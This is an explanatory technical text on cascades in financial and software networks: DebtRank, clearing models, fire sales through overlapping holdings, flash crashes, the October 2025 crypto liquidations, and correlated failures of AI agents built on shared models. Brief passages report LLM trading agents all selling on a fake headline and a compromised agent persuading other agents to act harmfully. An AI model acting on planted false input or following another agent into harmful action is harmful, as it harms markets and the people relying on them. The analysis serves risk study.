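*Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, by Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016), shows that adding links can create loops and make a stable network unstable, even when no bank's own accounts show more risk. The study used the 2013 balance sheets of the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union. It started from random networks without loops, which have a spectral radius of zero, and added one loan at a time, each time spreading the banks' existing lending over more links. Some networks became unstable with only 3 percent of the possible links present. Several alternated between stable and unstable before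 becoming permanently unstable, because a new link that closes no loop reduces the weight of existing loops.

The same can happen with software. Suppose seven programs all depend on one data feed, each with a weight of 1.2. There are no loops, so an error that starts in one program stays there. The programs' owners then reduce their reliance on the feed by spreading the 1.2 equally over the feed and the six other programs. Each input now has a weight of about 0.171, and no single input can make a program fail. But the spectral radius is 6 × 0.171 = 1.03, so a small error in any of the programs can grow until one fails.

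Loops that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, so checking them one by one can miss the danger. Suppose a central service belongs to two loops of three services each, and all the weights are 0.8. Each loop returns 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of an error to the centre. Together they return about 102 percent, so the error grows with each pass.

This seems to contradict Gai and Kapadia, whose dense networks nearly always stopped a single failure. The results differ because losses smaller than a bank's capital have no effect on other banks in Gai and Kapadia's model, while every loss has an effect in the 2015 DebtRank. Bardoscia and colleagues show that a spectral radius below 1 still guarantees stability if lenders react weakly to a borrower's small losses and more strongly as it nears default. Above 1, the network may or may not be stable under such a rule, so for programs that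 tolerate small errors, a value above 1 is a reason to run a simulation.

Klinčić and colleagues calculate the largest shock that causes no further failures, which the spectral radius also does not measure. In the four-service network, a shock that uses up the same share of every service's capacity causes no failure if that share is below 36 percent. D fails first because its distress grows to 2.75 times the original amount. D is therefore the most vulnerable service, even though its own failure would harm no other. In contrast, the European banks in the 2015 study that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable.

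### Losses that grow and losses that only move

Losses grow as they spread in DebtRank, whereas the older clearing model that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001 only redistributes them. As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a bank that cannot pay in full divides what it has, including payments from its own debtors, among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each. The clearing model finds a set of payments that satisfies this rule for all banks at once.

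Suppose bank X has assets of €14 million and owes €10 million to bank Y, which has no debts and plenty of capital. X's equity is €4 million.

| Loss on X's assets | Clearing: loss of equity at X and Y | Clearing: total | DebtRank: loss of equity at X and Y | DebtRank: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2m | €2m and €0 | €2m | €2m and €5m | €7m |
| €6m | €4m and €2m | €6m | €4m and €10m | €14m |

After the smaller loss, X can still pay in full, so Y loses nothing in the clearing model. Under DebtRank, Y writes off half the loan because X has lost half its equity. After the larger loss, X has €8 million left and pays all of it to Y in the clearing model, whereas under DebtRank Y recovers nothing.

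Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016) proved in *Rethinking Financial Contagion* that, for any network and shock, clearing produces losses no larger than those from the 2015 version of DebtRank. If the banks owe money only to one another, clearing leaves their total loss equal to the initial loss, so the links affect only who bears it. Visentin and colleagues argue that many earlier studies found little contagion between banks because they used a model that rules out amplification.

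Visentin and colleagues compared the models on the 50 largest listed EU banks from 2005 to 2015. A fall of 1 percent in the banks' outside assets caused almost no further losses under the clearing model but substantial ones under DebtRank. In a test on data from 2010, the models gave similar results once the fall exceeded about 3 percent, because the initial shock alone then caused most banks to fail.

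The clearing model is probably too optimistic for a crisis. It assumes that a failed bank's assets sell immediately at full value, without legal costs, and that everyone knows who owes what. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, estimated that two thirds of the losses from counterparty risk in the 2008 crisis came from lower valuations and one third from defaults. Losses can therefore spread before anyone defaults, though not necessarily in the proportions DebtRank assumes. Visentin and colleagues acknowledge that banks do not normally revalue plain loans to one another in this way. If X survives and repays the loan, Y gets back the €5 million it wrote off.

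For programs, a clearing model suits servers that take over one another's work. DebtRank is closer to how a wrong price spreads, since every program that reads the price receives the full error.

### Replacing equity, exposure and value

Battiston and colleagues describe DebtRank as suitable for any directed, weighted network, but they tested it on financial institutions, as did Bardoscia, Diem and their colleagues. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* extends such measures only to ordinary companies. None of these studies shows how well DebtRank ranks software services or AI agents. To apply it to such services or agents, the analyst has to replace three financial quantities.

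| For banks | For programs | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Error tolerance: the largest error in a program's output that still leaves it usable | Increase the error in test outputs until users or checks reject them |
| Exposure | Dependence: the output error caused by each unit of error in an input | Corrupt one input of a test copy and measure the change in its output |
| Value | Share of the final output, such as completed orders | Trace completed orders back through the programs that handled them |

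With gᵢⱼ for the dependence of program j on program i, and τ for tolerance, the impact is

Wᵢⱼ = min(1, gᵢⱼ τᵢ / τⱼ).

Suppose a pricing program's output is unusable once it is more than 5 percent wrong. A 1 percent error in the price causes a 2 percent error in a purchasing agent's orders, and the company can accept orders up to 20 percent wrong. The pricing program's impact on the agent is then 2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5.

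This describes a program that goes wrong gradually. A crash may have very different effects, so the analyst should measure them directly by switching off the program in a test environment. For example, an agent might correctly wait when a price is missing but act on a price that is wrong.

Tolerance also differs from equity in its effect on loops. If two banks lend to each other, more equity at either bank weakens the loop between them. In a loop of programs, the tolerances cancel out when the analyst multiplies the weights, leaving only the dependences, as long as no weight has reached its maximum of 1. If the agent accepted orders that were up to 40 percent wrong instead of 20 percent, it would appear safer, but errors would return through the loop exactly as before. Stopping them requires a change in behaviour, such as a check that rejects implausible prices.

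One order can pass through several programs. If the analyst credits its full value to each of them, the total exceeds the company's actual sales. Dividing the value among the programs avoids this but requires an arbitrary split. A simpler method is to assign all the value to the programs that deliver the final output.

The meaning of a DebtRank score depends on how the analyst defines distress. If distress is the share of a program's error tolerance that has been used up, the score measures how much value is under stress rather than how much is lost, because a program that has used half its tolerance may still do its job perfectly. To estimate a loss in money, the analyst should define distress as the missing share of a program's useful output and measure the impacts in the same terms.

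### Testing whether the ranking holds

Since all these estimates contain errors, the analyst should check whether reasonable changes in them affect the ranking. In the four-service network, they do.

| Assumptions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 version | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.352 | 0 |
| 2012 version | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.352 | 0 |
| 2015 version, including the service's own loss | 0.508 | 0.620 | 0.552 | 0.400 |
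| 2015 version, with all value assigned to D | 0.329 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0 |
| 2015 version, passing on the square of distress | 0.210 | 0.272 | 0.333 | 0 |

The last row represents programs that absorb small errors better than large ones. A program with a distress of 0.5 affects others as if its distress were 0.25. Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) developed a family of such rules in *Distress propagation in complex networks*. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes these rules as a soft threshold, because small losses do not grow as they spread but losses can still spread before a default. An engineer can test for this behaviour by injecting an error of half the usual size and checking whether the effect is less than half as large.

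A ranks first in one row but last among A, B and C in every other row except the second. C always ranks first or second. An engineer with time to protect only one service should therefore probably choose C, even though A has the highest score in the 2015 version. If the damage from a failure includes the loss of the failed service's own output, B is also a strong candidate.

Measurement errors can also change the order. A's score in the 2015 version is proportional to its impact on B. If the true impact is 0.43 instead of 0.50, C overtakes A. If it is below 0.39, B does too. To test all the estimates together, the analyst can draw each one at random from its plausible range and recompute the scores, repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often each service comes first. Errors that share a source should vary together. For example, if the same test understated all of B's impacts, the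 analyst should raise them together.

Missing links need a separate test, because varying the known weights never creates a new link. If D also wrote data that A reads, with an impact of 0.5, D's score would rise from 0 to 0.19. This problem was more severe in the bank studies, because balance sheets show how much a bank lends in total but not to whom. Bardoscia and colleagues generated 100 possible networks that matched the totals and reported the range of results, and Visentin and colleagues generated 1,000 for every quarter. An analyst of programs can add plausible unrecorded links and see which services move up the ranking.

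The strongest check is to disable the services one at a time in a test environment and compare the measured losses with the scores, as some researchers have done with centrality measures and AI agents. For four services this takes only four trials, and the measured losses can then replace the scores. DebtRank is more useful when there are hundreds of services, and the engineer can then disable a random sample as well as the highest-ranked ones. Testing only the highest-ranked services would miss a dangerous one that the method had ranked too low.

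## Cascades through a shared price or a shared model

In threshold models and DebtRank, trouble spreads along links between particular actors. A map of those links doesn't show cascades that run through a shared price or failures that come from a shared AI model. To find them, the analyst needs a table with actors as rows and the things they share as columns.

### From a table of holdings to an overlap matrix

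Let Hᵢₐ be the value of asset a that fund i holds, and let Dₐ be the market depth of that asset. In a linear model of price impact, selling an amount q lowers the price by the fraction q/Dₐ. If each fund j sells a share Γⱼ of its portfolio, the price of asset a falls by Σⱼ Γⱼ Hⱼₐ / Dₐ. Fund i loses that fraction of its holding in every asset, so its total loss is

Lᵢ = Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ Γⱼ, with Ωᵢⱼ = Σₐ Hᵢₐ Hⱼₐ / Dₐ.

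In the overlap matrix Ω, the entry Ωᵢⱼ is the amount that i loses if j sells everything. *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing* (Cont and Schaanning, 2017) derives the matrix in this form. The formula assumes that sellers receive only the lower price that follows their sale. A shared holding adds more to Ωᵢⱼ when the asset is thinly traded than when its market is deep.

Suppose three funds hold two assets. Each fund has €100 million of assets and €10 million of equity, and has borrowed the rest.

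| | Asset X | Asset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | €100m | €0 |
| Fund B | €40m | €60m |
| Fund C | €0 | €100m |
| Market depth | €1,000m | €750m |

The overlap between A and B is 100 × 40 / 1,000 = €4 million, and between B and C it is 60 × 100 / 750 = €8 million. A and C have no overlap. If a fund's assets exceed 12 times its equity, its lender makes it sell until the ratio is back to 10.

In the first round, a fault in A's program makes it sell everything. X falls by 10 percent. A loses €10 million, which is all its equity, B loses €4 million, and C loses nothing. B now has €96 million of assets and €6 million of equity, a ratio of 16. It may keep only €60 million of assets, so it must sell €36 million, or 37.5 percent of each holding.

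In the second round, B's sales lower X by 1.35 percent and Y by 3 percent. B loses another €2.3 million and C loses €3 million, although C shares no asset with A. C's ratio is now 13.9, so it must sell €27 million of Y, which costs it about €3.5 million, more than the loss that forced the sale. C's losses would then grow even if B stopped selling. The diagonal of the overlap matrix shows this effect of C on itself, while in a map of direct links C would seem to be failing alone.

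The cascade depends as much on market depth as on the holdings. If X had a depth of €3 billion, A's sale would cost B only €1.3 million. B can lose up to €1.8 million before it breaches its limit, so the cascade would end in the first round. Depth is hard to estimate and tends to shrink when buyers withdraw, which is when the analyst most needs an accurate estimate.

### How much overlap adds to bank losses

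Cont and Schaanning applied their model to 90 European banks, using European Banking Authority data on the banks' holdings. In the stress scenarios they studied, forced sales accounted for more than 35 percent of total losses and destroyed 20 to 40 percent of the banks' equity. Losses spread widely only when the shock exceeded a critical size, because banks in the model do not sell until they breach a limit. In most examples, the sales stopped after 5 to 10 rounds.

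Many banks also lost money because of shocks to assets they did not own. Suppose Spanish mortgages fall in value and the banks that hold them sell government bonds to reduce their debts. The sales lower bond prices, so a bank with no Spanish mortgages loses money on its bonds. Cont and Schaanning call this an indirect exposure. A supervisor could get the same total loss from a simpler test that ignores these sales by assuming a bigger initial shock, but that test would assign the losses to the wrong banks.

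In *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv*, Pekárek (2022) combined this model with a related one and found that forced sales increased the losses in the EU's 2018 stress test by 69 percent. Losses from forced sales would then make up about 41 percent of the total. This agrees with the earlier result but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies share part of their method.

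Accounting for overlapping holdings can also change which banks rank as important. In *Monitoring indirect contagion*, Cont and Schaanning (2019) computed indicators from holdings and market depth and found that ranking banks by these indicators gave different results from ranking them by size. The indicators correlated with losses in simulated fire sales, which is weaker evidence than predicting losses in a real one.

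*Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2018) uses better data, from Mexico's central bank, which records every security that each bank holds, day by day. These records made it possible to compare exposures through overlapping portfolios with direct exposures for 43 banks. The paper assumes that selling 5 percent of a security lowers its price by 5 percent. On that assumption, exposures through overlap came to about 1 trillion pesos, three times the direct exposures. The paper also calculates DebtRank for the two kinds of exposure separately and together, and finds that counting only direct exposures understates systemic risk by up to half.

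The combined DebtRank was always larger than the sum of the two separate ones. Losses can follow some routes only in the combined network, for instance when a bank fails to repay a loan, its lender sells shares, and a third bank that owns those shares takes a loss. The threefold difference depends on the assumed price impact, because if prices fell by half as much, overlap exposures would be half as large. Poledna and colleagues also left out government bonds, which many banks hold in common.

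### Flash crashes that spread between assets

These bank models treat price impact as a fixed number. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, instead simulated the trading that produces it. Their model has 50 funds and 50 assets, each asset with its own order book (the list of waiting offers to buy and sell). Simulated market makers, high-frequency traders and slower investors place orders according to simple rules, which an earlier study had fitted to data from the 2010 Flash Crash. The funds all borrow from one bank. When a fund's ratio of debt to capital rises too far above its starting value, the fund sells some of every asset it owns, in orders of up to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume.

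Each run covers about 83 minutes of trading. A fifth of the way through, a large seller causes a flash crash in one asset. Paulin and colleagues define a flash crash as a fall of 5 percent within five minutes. They then count the funds that go bankrupt and the other assets that crash.

Leverage had the clearest effect. As debt increased, the system changed abruptly from almost no funds failing to almost all of them failing. Raising the bank's tolerance had a similar effect in the opposite direction. When debt is three times capital, a fund with a tolerance of 1 percent has to sell after its portfolio falls by only 0.25 percent. A tolerance of 3 percent allows a fall of about 0.73 percent, and at that level crashes almost stopped spreading.

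Contagion first rose and then fell as the number of assets each fund held increased. With debt of twice capital, contagion was rare when each fund held a single asset and few funds shared one. It became much more common when funds held 5 to 10 percent of the assets, because a crash could then reach other funds through shared holdings. It became rarer again when funds held still more assets. A 5 percent crash in one of five equal holdings costs a fund 1 percent of its portfolio, but in one of fifty it costs 0.1 percent, which is too little to force a sale. Each fund also spreads its own sales over more markets. Elliott, Golub and Jackson found the same rise and fall for diversification in their model of cross-holdings.

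When the funds' debt was three times their capital, holding more assets was no longer protective. Their sales were large enough to crash many markets at once, so the extra holdings only gave the crash more ways to spread.

Crowding, the tendency of funds to pick the same assets, usually made contagion more likely, but at high leverage it made contagion less likely for most levels of diversification. In crowded networks the funds put their largest investments into the same few assets and very little into others, so a crash that started in one of those others sometimes died out. When Paulin and colleagues gave every fund equal investments in all assets, the difference between crowded and uncrowded networks vanished, which supports this explanation. They started each crash in a randomly chosen asset, and crowding would probably offer less protection if crashes tended to start in the most popular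 assets.

Crashes also spread too fast for regulators to react. Paulin and colleagues report a top speed of about 200 flash crashes per minute. They say this means five minutes between the first crash and most of the others, but their formula gives about 12 seconds with 50 assets. Even five minutes would leave little time to react, so they favour preventive measures.

The simulation shows that forced selling alone can spread a flash crash from one asset to another. Its percentages are less useful as forecasts because all the funds have the same capital and debt limit, none keeps spare cash, and the traders never learn from a crash. Paulin and colleagues also had no data on how much tolerance real banks allow.

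### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges run a similar process with few people involved. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. A trader who bets on a rise puts up a margin, and the exchange's software closes the position when the remaining margin becomes too small. If the trader buys at price P₀ with leverage L, and the exchange requires a margin of at least a fraction m of the position's value, the software closes the position at

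P = P₀ (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m).

With m at 1 percent, a position with a leverage of 5 reaches its limit when the price has fallen by 19 percent. The limit is 9 percent with a leverage of 10 and 4 percent with a leverage of 20. At the limit, the software closes the position by selling, which lowers the price and can bring the next group of traders to their limit.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth within hours, and many smaller coins fell much further. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from exchanges, counted about $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting some 1.6 million traders. The $19 billion is the total size of the positions. With a leverage of 10, the traders would have put up about $2 billion of their own money.

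If a position on an exchange loses more than its margin, an insurance fund covers the difference. If the fund cannot, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging: it closes profitable positions on the other side, usually starting with those that combine high profit with high leverage. This avoids another sale on the market, but it can harm traders who had protected themselves. For example, a trader might own 100 coins and hold a contract that bets on a fall in the price of 100 coins, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the contract, the trader's coins are unprotected, and the trader may have to sell them. Auto-deleveraging therefore creates a direct link between two traders who were previously connected only through a shared price.

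CoinGlass said the true total of liquidations was probably higher than reported, because Binance, the largest exchange, reported only one liquidation per second. Binance's part in the crash is disputed. Traders there could use USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, as margin. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Critics argue that Binance valued the token at the price in its own thin market and so closed positions that should have survived. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation but said the wider market had reached its low before the token fell. Some traders suspect a deliberate attack, for which there is no public proof, and others say certain exchanges closed more of the profitable positions than they needed to.

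An analyst would need each account's positions and margin minute by minute to settle these questions, but exchanges do not publish them. The dispute does show that a table of holdings should include collateral, because two traders who bet on different coins can fail together if both have posted the same token as margin.

### Actors that make the same mistake

For programs built on shared AI models, the table's columns list models, data feeds and software libraries. A price cascade develops in rounds, but a flaw in a shared model can affect every program at once.

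Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible, as they would be to people. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to.

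*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.68, by the same formula for effective sample size that gave 91 independent observations for Ogburn's 1,000 programs. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

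Wang and Saxena also tested such agents in a shared market. They gave three language models from different companies a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sell orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. The agents in the first test fail from a common cause, while in the second each agent's selling also lowers the price and leads others to sell. The number of agents needed to crash a real market depends on how much each one owns relative to the market's depth, so the figure of 400 does not carry over directly.

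### Why cutting links leaves a floor of risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, separate these two dangers mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their theory, contagion between agents that depend on one another has a critical point, as in Watts's model, and dividing the network can keep contagion below that point. The shared model adds a minimum level of risk, or floor, that neither dividing the network nor adding agents can lower.

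A simple example shows why. In a very large group of agents, each fails independently on 1 percent of days. The shared model has a fault on 2 percent of days, and every agent that uses it fails on those days. The measure of risk is the average share of agents that fail on the worst 1 percent of days, which economists call the expected shortfall.

| Models in use, each with an equal share of agents | Average share failing on the worst 1% of days |
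|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 22% |
| No shared faults | 1% |

The agents in this example have no links between them, so the first row shows the risk that remains even after an engineer cuts every link. Adding links would make ordinary days worse, because one agent's failure could then cause others to fail. It would not change the worst days with a single model, when every agent has already failed. Adding agents would not help, because they would fail on the same days. Using more models lowers the remaining risk, but the table assumes that their faults are independent. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors, which suggests that the real benefit is smaller.

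Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that defer to one another. If an agent is more likely to act when others do, the group's average harm and the floor both rise. If agents defer more under stress, they can all fail together even without a shared fault. If a compromised agent can persuade others to do something harmful, closing the technical connections between them may not contain the damage. A widely used model is also an attractive target, since the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents while the attack may require the same resources.

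These results are theoretical. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and say fitting the model to real data remains the central open problem. The floor follows almost directly from assuming a fault that affects all agents, so the important unknown is how often such faults occur and how many agents they reach. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) likewise links systemic risk to shared infrastructure and a lack of variety among models, and says the paper's small empirical study does not validate the whole framework.

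Their strongest claim, that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, rests on the assumption that no review can stop the harmful action in time. This may be true of a payment that settles immediately, but an exchange can reject an order before it trades. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic trading halts and hard loss limits prevented the crashes, although every agent still made the same decision. Both controls worked outside the language model, so its mistake did not affect them. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

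An engineer can estimate part of the floor for a group of agents by switching off every connection between them in a test environment and giving them all the same misleading input. The share that fails shows how much of the group that fault would affect. Repeating the test with half the agents moved to another model shows how much protection the second model adds.

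## Following cascades in time at machine speed

A network summed over an hour shows which actors contacted which but not in what order, and a failure can only follow contacts in the order they happened. Suppose program B messages C at second 1, and program A messages B at second 2. The summed network links A to B and B to C, so it contains a path from A to C. But a fault that started in A could not have reached C along that path, because B had already messaged C when A's message arrived.

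A time-respecting path is a chain of contacts in which each contact happens after the one before it. A node's temporal reachability is the set of nodes it can reach by such paths from a given start time. In an ordinary network, if A can reach B and B can reach C, then A can reach C. With timed contacts this may not hold, because B's contacts with C may all happen before A reaches B.

Watts's threshold model and DebtRank both assume that every link is available throughout the cascade. This is reasonable for a loan that runs for months, but a message connects two programs only at the moment one of them sends it.

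### Finding everything a failure can reach

A single pass through the record finds every program that a failure could have reached:

1. Sort the contacts by time.
2. Give the program that failed first its time of failure as an arrival time. The others have no arrival time yet.
3. Take the contacts in order. For a contact from u to v at time t, check whether u has an arrival time at least δ before t. Here δ is the processing delay, the time a program takes before an error it has received affects what it sends.
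4. If so, and v has no arrival time yet, give v the arrival time t.

In the following example, program A fails at 0 milliseconds (ms) and messages arrive instantly.

| Time | Contact | No processing delay | Processing delay of 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | B to C | No effect, B is healthy | No effect, B is healthy |
| 20 ms | A to B | Reaches B | Reaches B |
| 25 ms | B to D | Reaches D | No effect, B has not processed the error |
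| 40 ms | D to E | Reaches E | No effect, D is healthy |
| 60 ms | B to C | Reaches C | Reaches C |

A's failure appears able to reach all four other programs in both the summed network and the pass without a delay. With a delay of 10 ms, it can reach only B and C. If A fails at 30 ms instead of 0, the failure reaches no other program, because A has already sent its only message.

The order of contacts can also change which program looks most dangerous. In the summed network, A can reach four programs and B only three. With the 10 ms delay and a failure at time 0, B still reaches three but A reaches only two. Temporal centrality measures account for the order of contacts. Temporal closeness, for example, is the sum of 1 divided by the time taken to reach each of the other programs, and B's score is about twice A's. Temporal betweenness counts the fastest time-respecting paths that run through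 a program. One such path runs through B, compared with three shortest paths in the summed network.

The pass assumes that a program keeps sending errors once it has failed. But if B restarts 30 ms after it fails, its message to C at 60 ms is harmless. When programs can restart, the analyst has to store all the times errors reached each program, because a later error can still spread after a restart has cleared an earlier one. The pass finds only the programs a failure could have reached, and the contagion rule determines which of them would fail.

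### Windows, delays and missing hours

An hour is a long time even for AI agents, which are slow compared with trading programs. Eziz (2026) measured how quickly comments on Moltbook got replies in the forum's first week in *Fast Response or Silence*. Only 9.6 percent got a reply, but half of those replies came within 4.55 seconds. An hour is about 790 times as long, so a network summed over an hour can mix up hundreds of successive reactions.

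A single processing delay will not suit every agent. The median reply took about 4.5 seconds in social communities and 103 seconds in philosophy communities, where a tenth of the replies took more than 47 minutes. These times include the wait before an agent looks at the thread, so the fastest replies are a better guide to processing delay than the average. The pass misses real routes if the analyst sets the delay too long and includes impossible ones if it is too short.

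Shorter windows also make price jumps harder to identify, because individual trades add noise. For this reason, Turiel and Aste (2022) used one-minute windows in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, a study of sudden price jumps in 300 Nasdaq stocks. They treated all jumps in the same minute as one event. They found that events involving more than about five stocks tended to include heavily traded ones such as Apple and Microsoft, and they suggest that fast traders may set off these events by withdrawing from many stocks at once. But one-minute data cannot show which stock fell first.

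Infrequent observation causes a similar problem. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for bursts in which at least five agents reacted to the same Moltbook post within ten minutes. The bursts lasted about four minutes on average. Posts with bursts later appeared more often in snapshots of the forum's feeds than similar posts without them. But the snapshots were 10.5 hours apart on average, too far apart to show whether the burst or the visibility came first. A burst may have made a post visible, or a post that was already visible may have attracted the burst, so Mukherjee and colleagues do not claim that the bursts caused the visibility.

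Eziz's archive contains no comments for 41.7 hours between 31 January and 2 February, so any path that depends on a comment from those hours will be missing from the analysis. The archive records 38,166 posts from the same period, which means the forum was running and the archive probably lost the comments. Li had treated an interruption of similar length as a platform outage.

### When the clocks disagree

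Suppose A's failure causes B to fail 1 ms later. If B's clock is 3 ms slow, the log shows B failing 2 ms before A, and the pass rules out the true cause. If every clock can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, the analyst can be sure of the order only when the recorded times are more than 2ε apart. When programs react in less time than that, timestamps alone cannot show which acted first.

From January 2018, European Union rules limited how far the clocks of trading venues and their members could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. These limits are a useful benchmark.

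| Who keeps the clock | Largest error allowed | Timestamps at least as fine as |
|---|---|---|
| Venue that responds to orders within 1 ms | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Slower electronic venue | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Member firm using high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Member firm trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second |

The clocks of two fast venues can both meet the strictest limit on clock error and still disagree by 200 microseconds. This is a long time for some trading hardware. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, mention a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. Finer timestamps would not help, because a clock can record nanoseconds and still be 100 microseconds wrong. Outside finance, few firms have to meet such limits, and the clocks of ordinary servers can differ by several milliseconds.

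An engineer can often recover the order of events without relying on timestamps. An exchange's matching software numbers the orders it processes, so their order on that exchange does not depend on anyone else's clock. Programs can also log the identifier of each message they act on. If program B logs that it acted on a message from program A, B must have acted after A sent the message, even if the timestamps are in the opposite order.

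The analyst can estimate the clock error from messages sent in both directions. Suppose messages from A to B seem to arrive 2 ms before A sends them, while those from B to A seem to take 6 ms. If messages travel equally fast both ways, the true travel time is 2 ms and B's clock is 4 ms behind A's. Where the order remains uncertain, the analyst can run the pass twice, once with only the steps whose order is certain and once with every step that could have happened. The true set of reachable programs lies between the two results.

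### Do bursts speed up a cascade?

Programs often send many messages in quick succession and then none for a while. A common measure of this burstiness is (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the mean time between contacts and σ is its standard deviation. It is −1 for perfectly regular contacts, 0 on average for contacts at random times, and close to 1 for extreme bursts.

Bursts of contacts on a link tend to delay a failure that arrives at a random moment, because it will probably arrive during a gap between bursts. The average wait until the next contact is (μ/2)(1 + σ²/μ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the time between contacts. The following figures are for a link that carries ten contacts every 100 seconds.

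| Timing of the contacts | Burstiness | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | −1 | 5 seconds |
| At random | 0 | 10 seconds |
| All ten within one second | 0.50 | 49 seconds |

But failures do not always arrive at random moments. If B sends its burst because it has just received a message from A, an error in A's message spreads almost immediately. Hawkes processes describe this kind of triggering. Bursts also matter for a program that fails only after three errors within a second, because a burst of errors can make it fail when the same number spread evenly over a longer time would not.

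To find out which effect is stronger in a particular record, an analyst can compare it with a null model, a randomised version of the data that keeps some features and destroys the one under test. The simplest version here shuffles the timestamps among all the contacts. This preserves the number of contacts on each link and in each hour, but removes the bursts on individual links and the triggering between links. The analyst then simulates the same cascade on the real and the shuffled data. If the failure spreads more slowly in the real data, the timing of contacts slows it down.

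Studies of human contacts have found that their timing can either slow spreading or speed it up. Karsai, Kivelä and colleagues (2011), in *Small but slow world*, simulated spreading on mobile phone calls and found that it was slower with the real call times than with shuffled ones. Rocha, Liljeros and Holme (2011) found that the real timing in a network of sexual contacts made simulated outbreaks faster, especially at the start. An analyst of programs therefore can't assume either effect without testing for it.

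A second null model helps explain the result by shifting each link's whole series of contacts forward or back in time by a random amount. Contacts that run past the end of the record wrap around to its beginning. This keeps the bursts on each link but removes the triggering between links. If a cascade becomes much slower after the shift, triggering was probably speeding it up. If all the actors are busy at the same hours, the analyst should shift by whole days, so that one trading program's Monday is compared with another's Tuesday.

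Pooling the gaps between actions from several agents can also make them look bursty when each acts at random, because some are faster than others. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 545,833 gaps from 100 very active Moltbook agents. Over a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second, and the distribution did not match that of random times. They concluded that the agents act in bursts, but differences in speed alone would make a pooled sample fail this test. If one agent acts every second on average and another every 100 seconds, both at random, their pooled gaps have a burstiness of 0.75.

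The busiest agent provides better evidence. It acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. If it had spread those actions at random over even a single day, the median gap would have been about one second. This agent clearly acted in bursts, but its behavior is weak evidence about the other 99.

### Crashes too fast for people

Johnson and colleagues searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. A move counted if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8 percent in total. They found 18,520 such moves. Those lasting 100 to 200 ms were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 ms.

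Johnson and colleagues then compared the sizes of the moves with a power law, a distribution that often fits price changes over longer periods. It was a good fit for events that lasted more than a second, but the fit became poor once they included crashes shorter than about 650 ms or spikes shorter than about 950 ms. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 ms to notice that the king is in checkmate. They therefore interpret the change as a transition from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines can react.

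They support this with a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last m price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) strategies. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and 100 traders seldom choose the same one. If m is 3, there are only 16, so many traders choose the same one. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together, which makes price swings grow in proportion to N instead of √N. Four times as many traders then produce swings four times as large instead of twice as large. Johnson and colleagues argue that very fast programs must be simple and therefore have a small m. The traders in the model affect one another only through the price.

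People probably cannot intervene in a crash that lasts less than 650 ms. The evidence that crowds of programs cause these crashes is weaker, because the price data do not identify the traders. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that testing them may require trader identities and details of each exchange.

Alternatively, many of these events may not be cascades. Suppose there are orders to buy 100 shares at $20.00, another 100 at $19.99, and so on. A single order to sell 1,800 shares trades at 18 prices, ending at $19.83. The price has fallen 17 times in a row, by 0.85 percent in total, perhaps in under a millisecond, so the move qualifies as an extreme event. But only one trader made a decision, and no program reacted to another.

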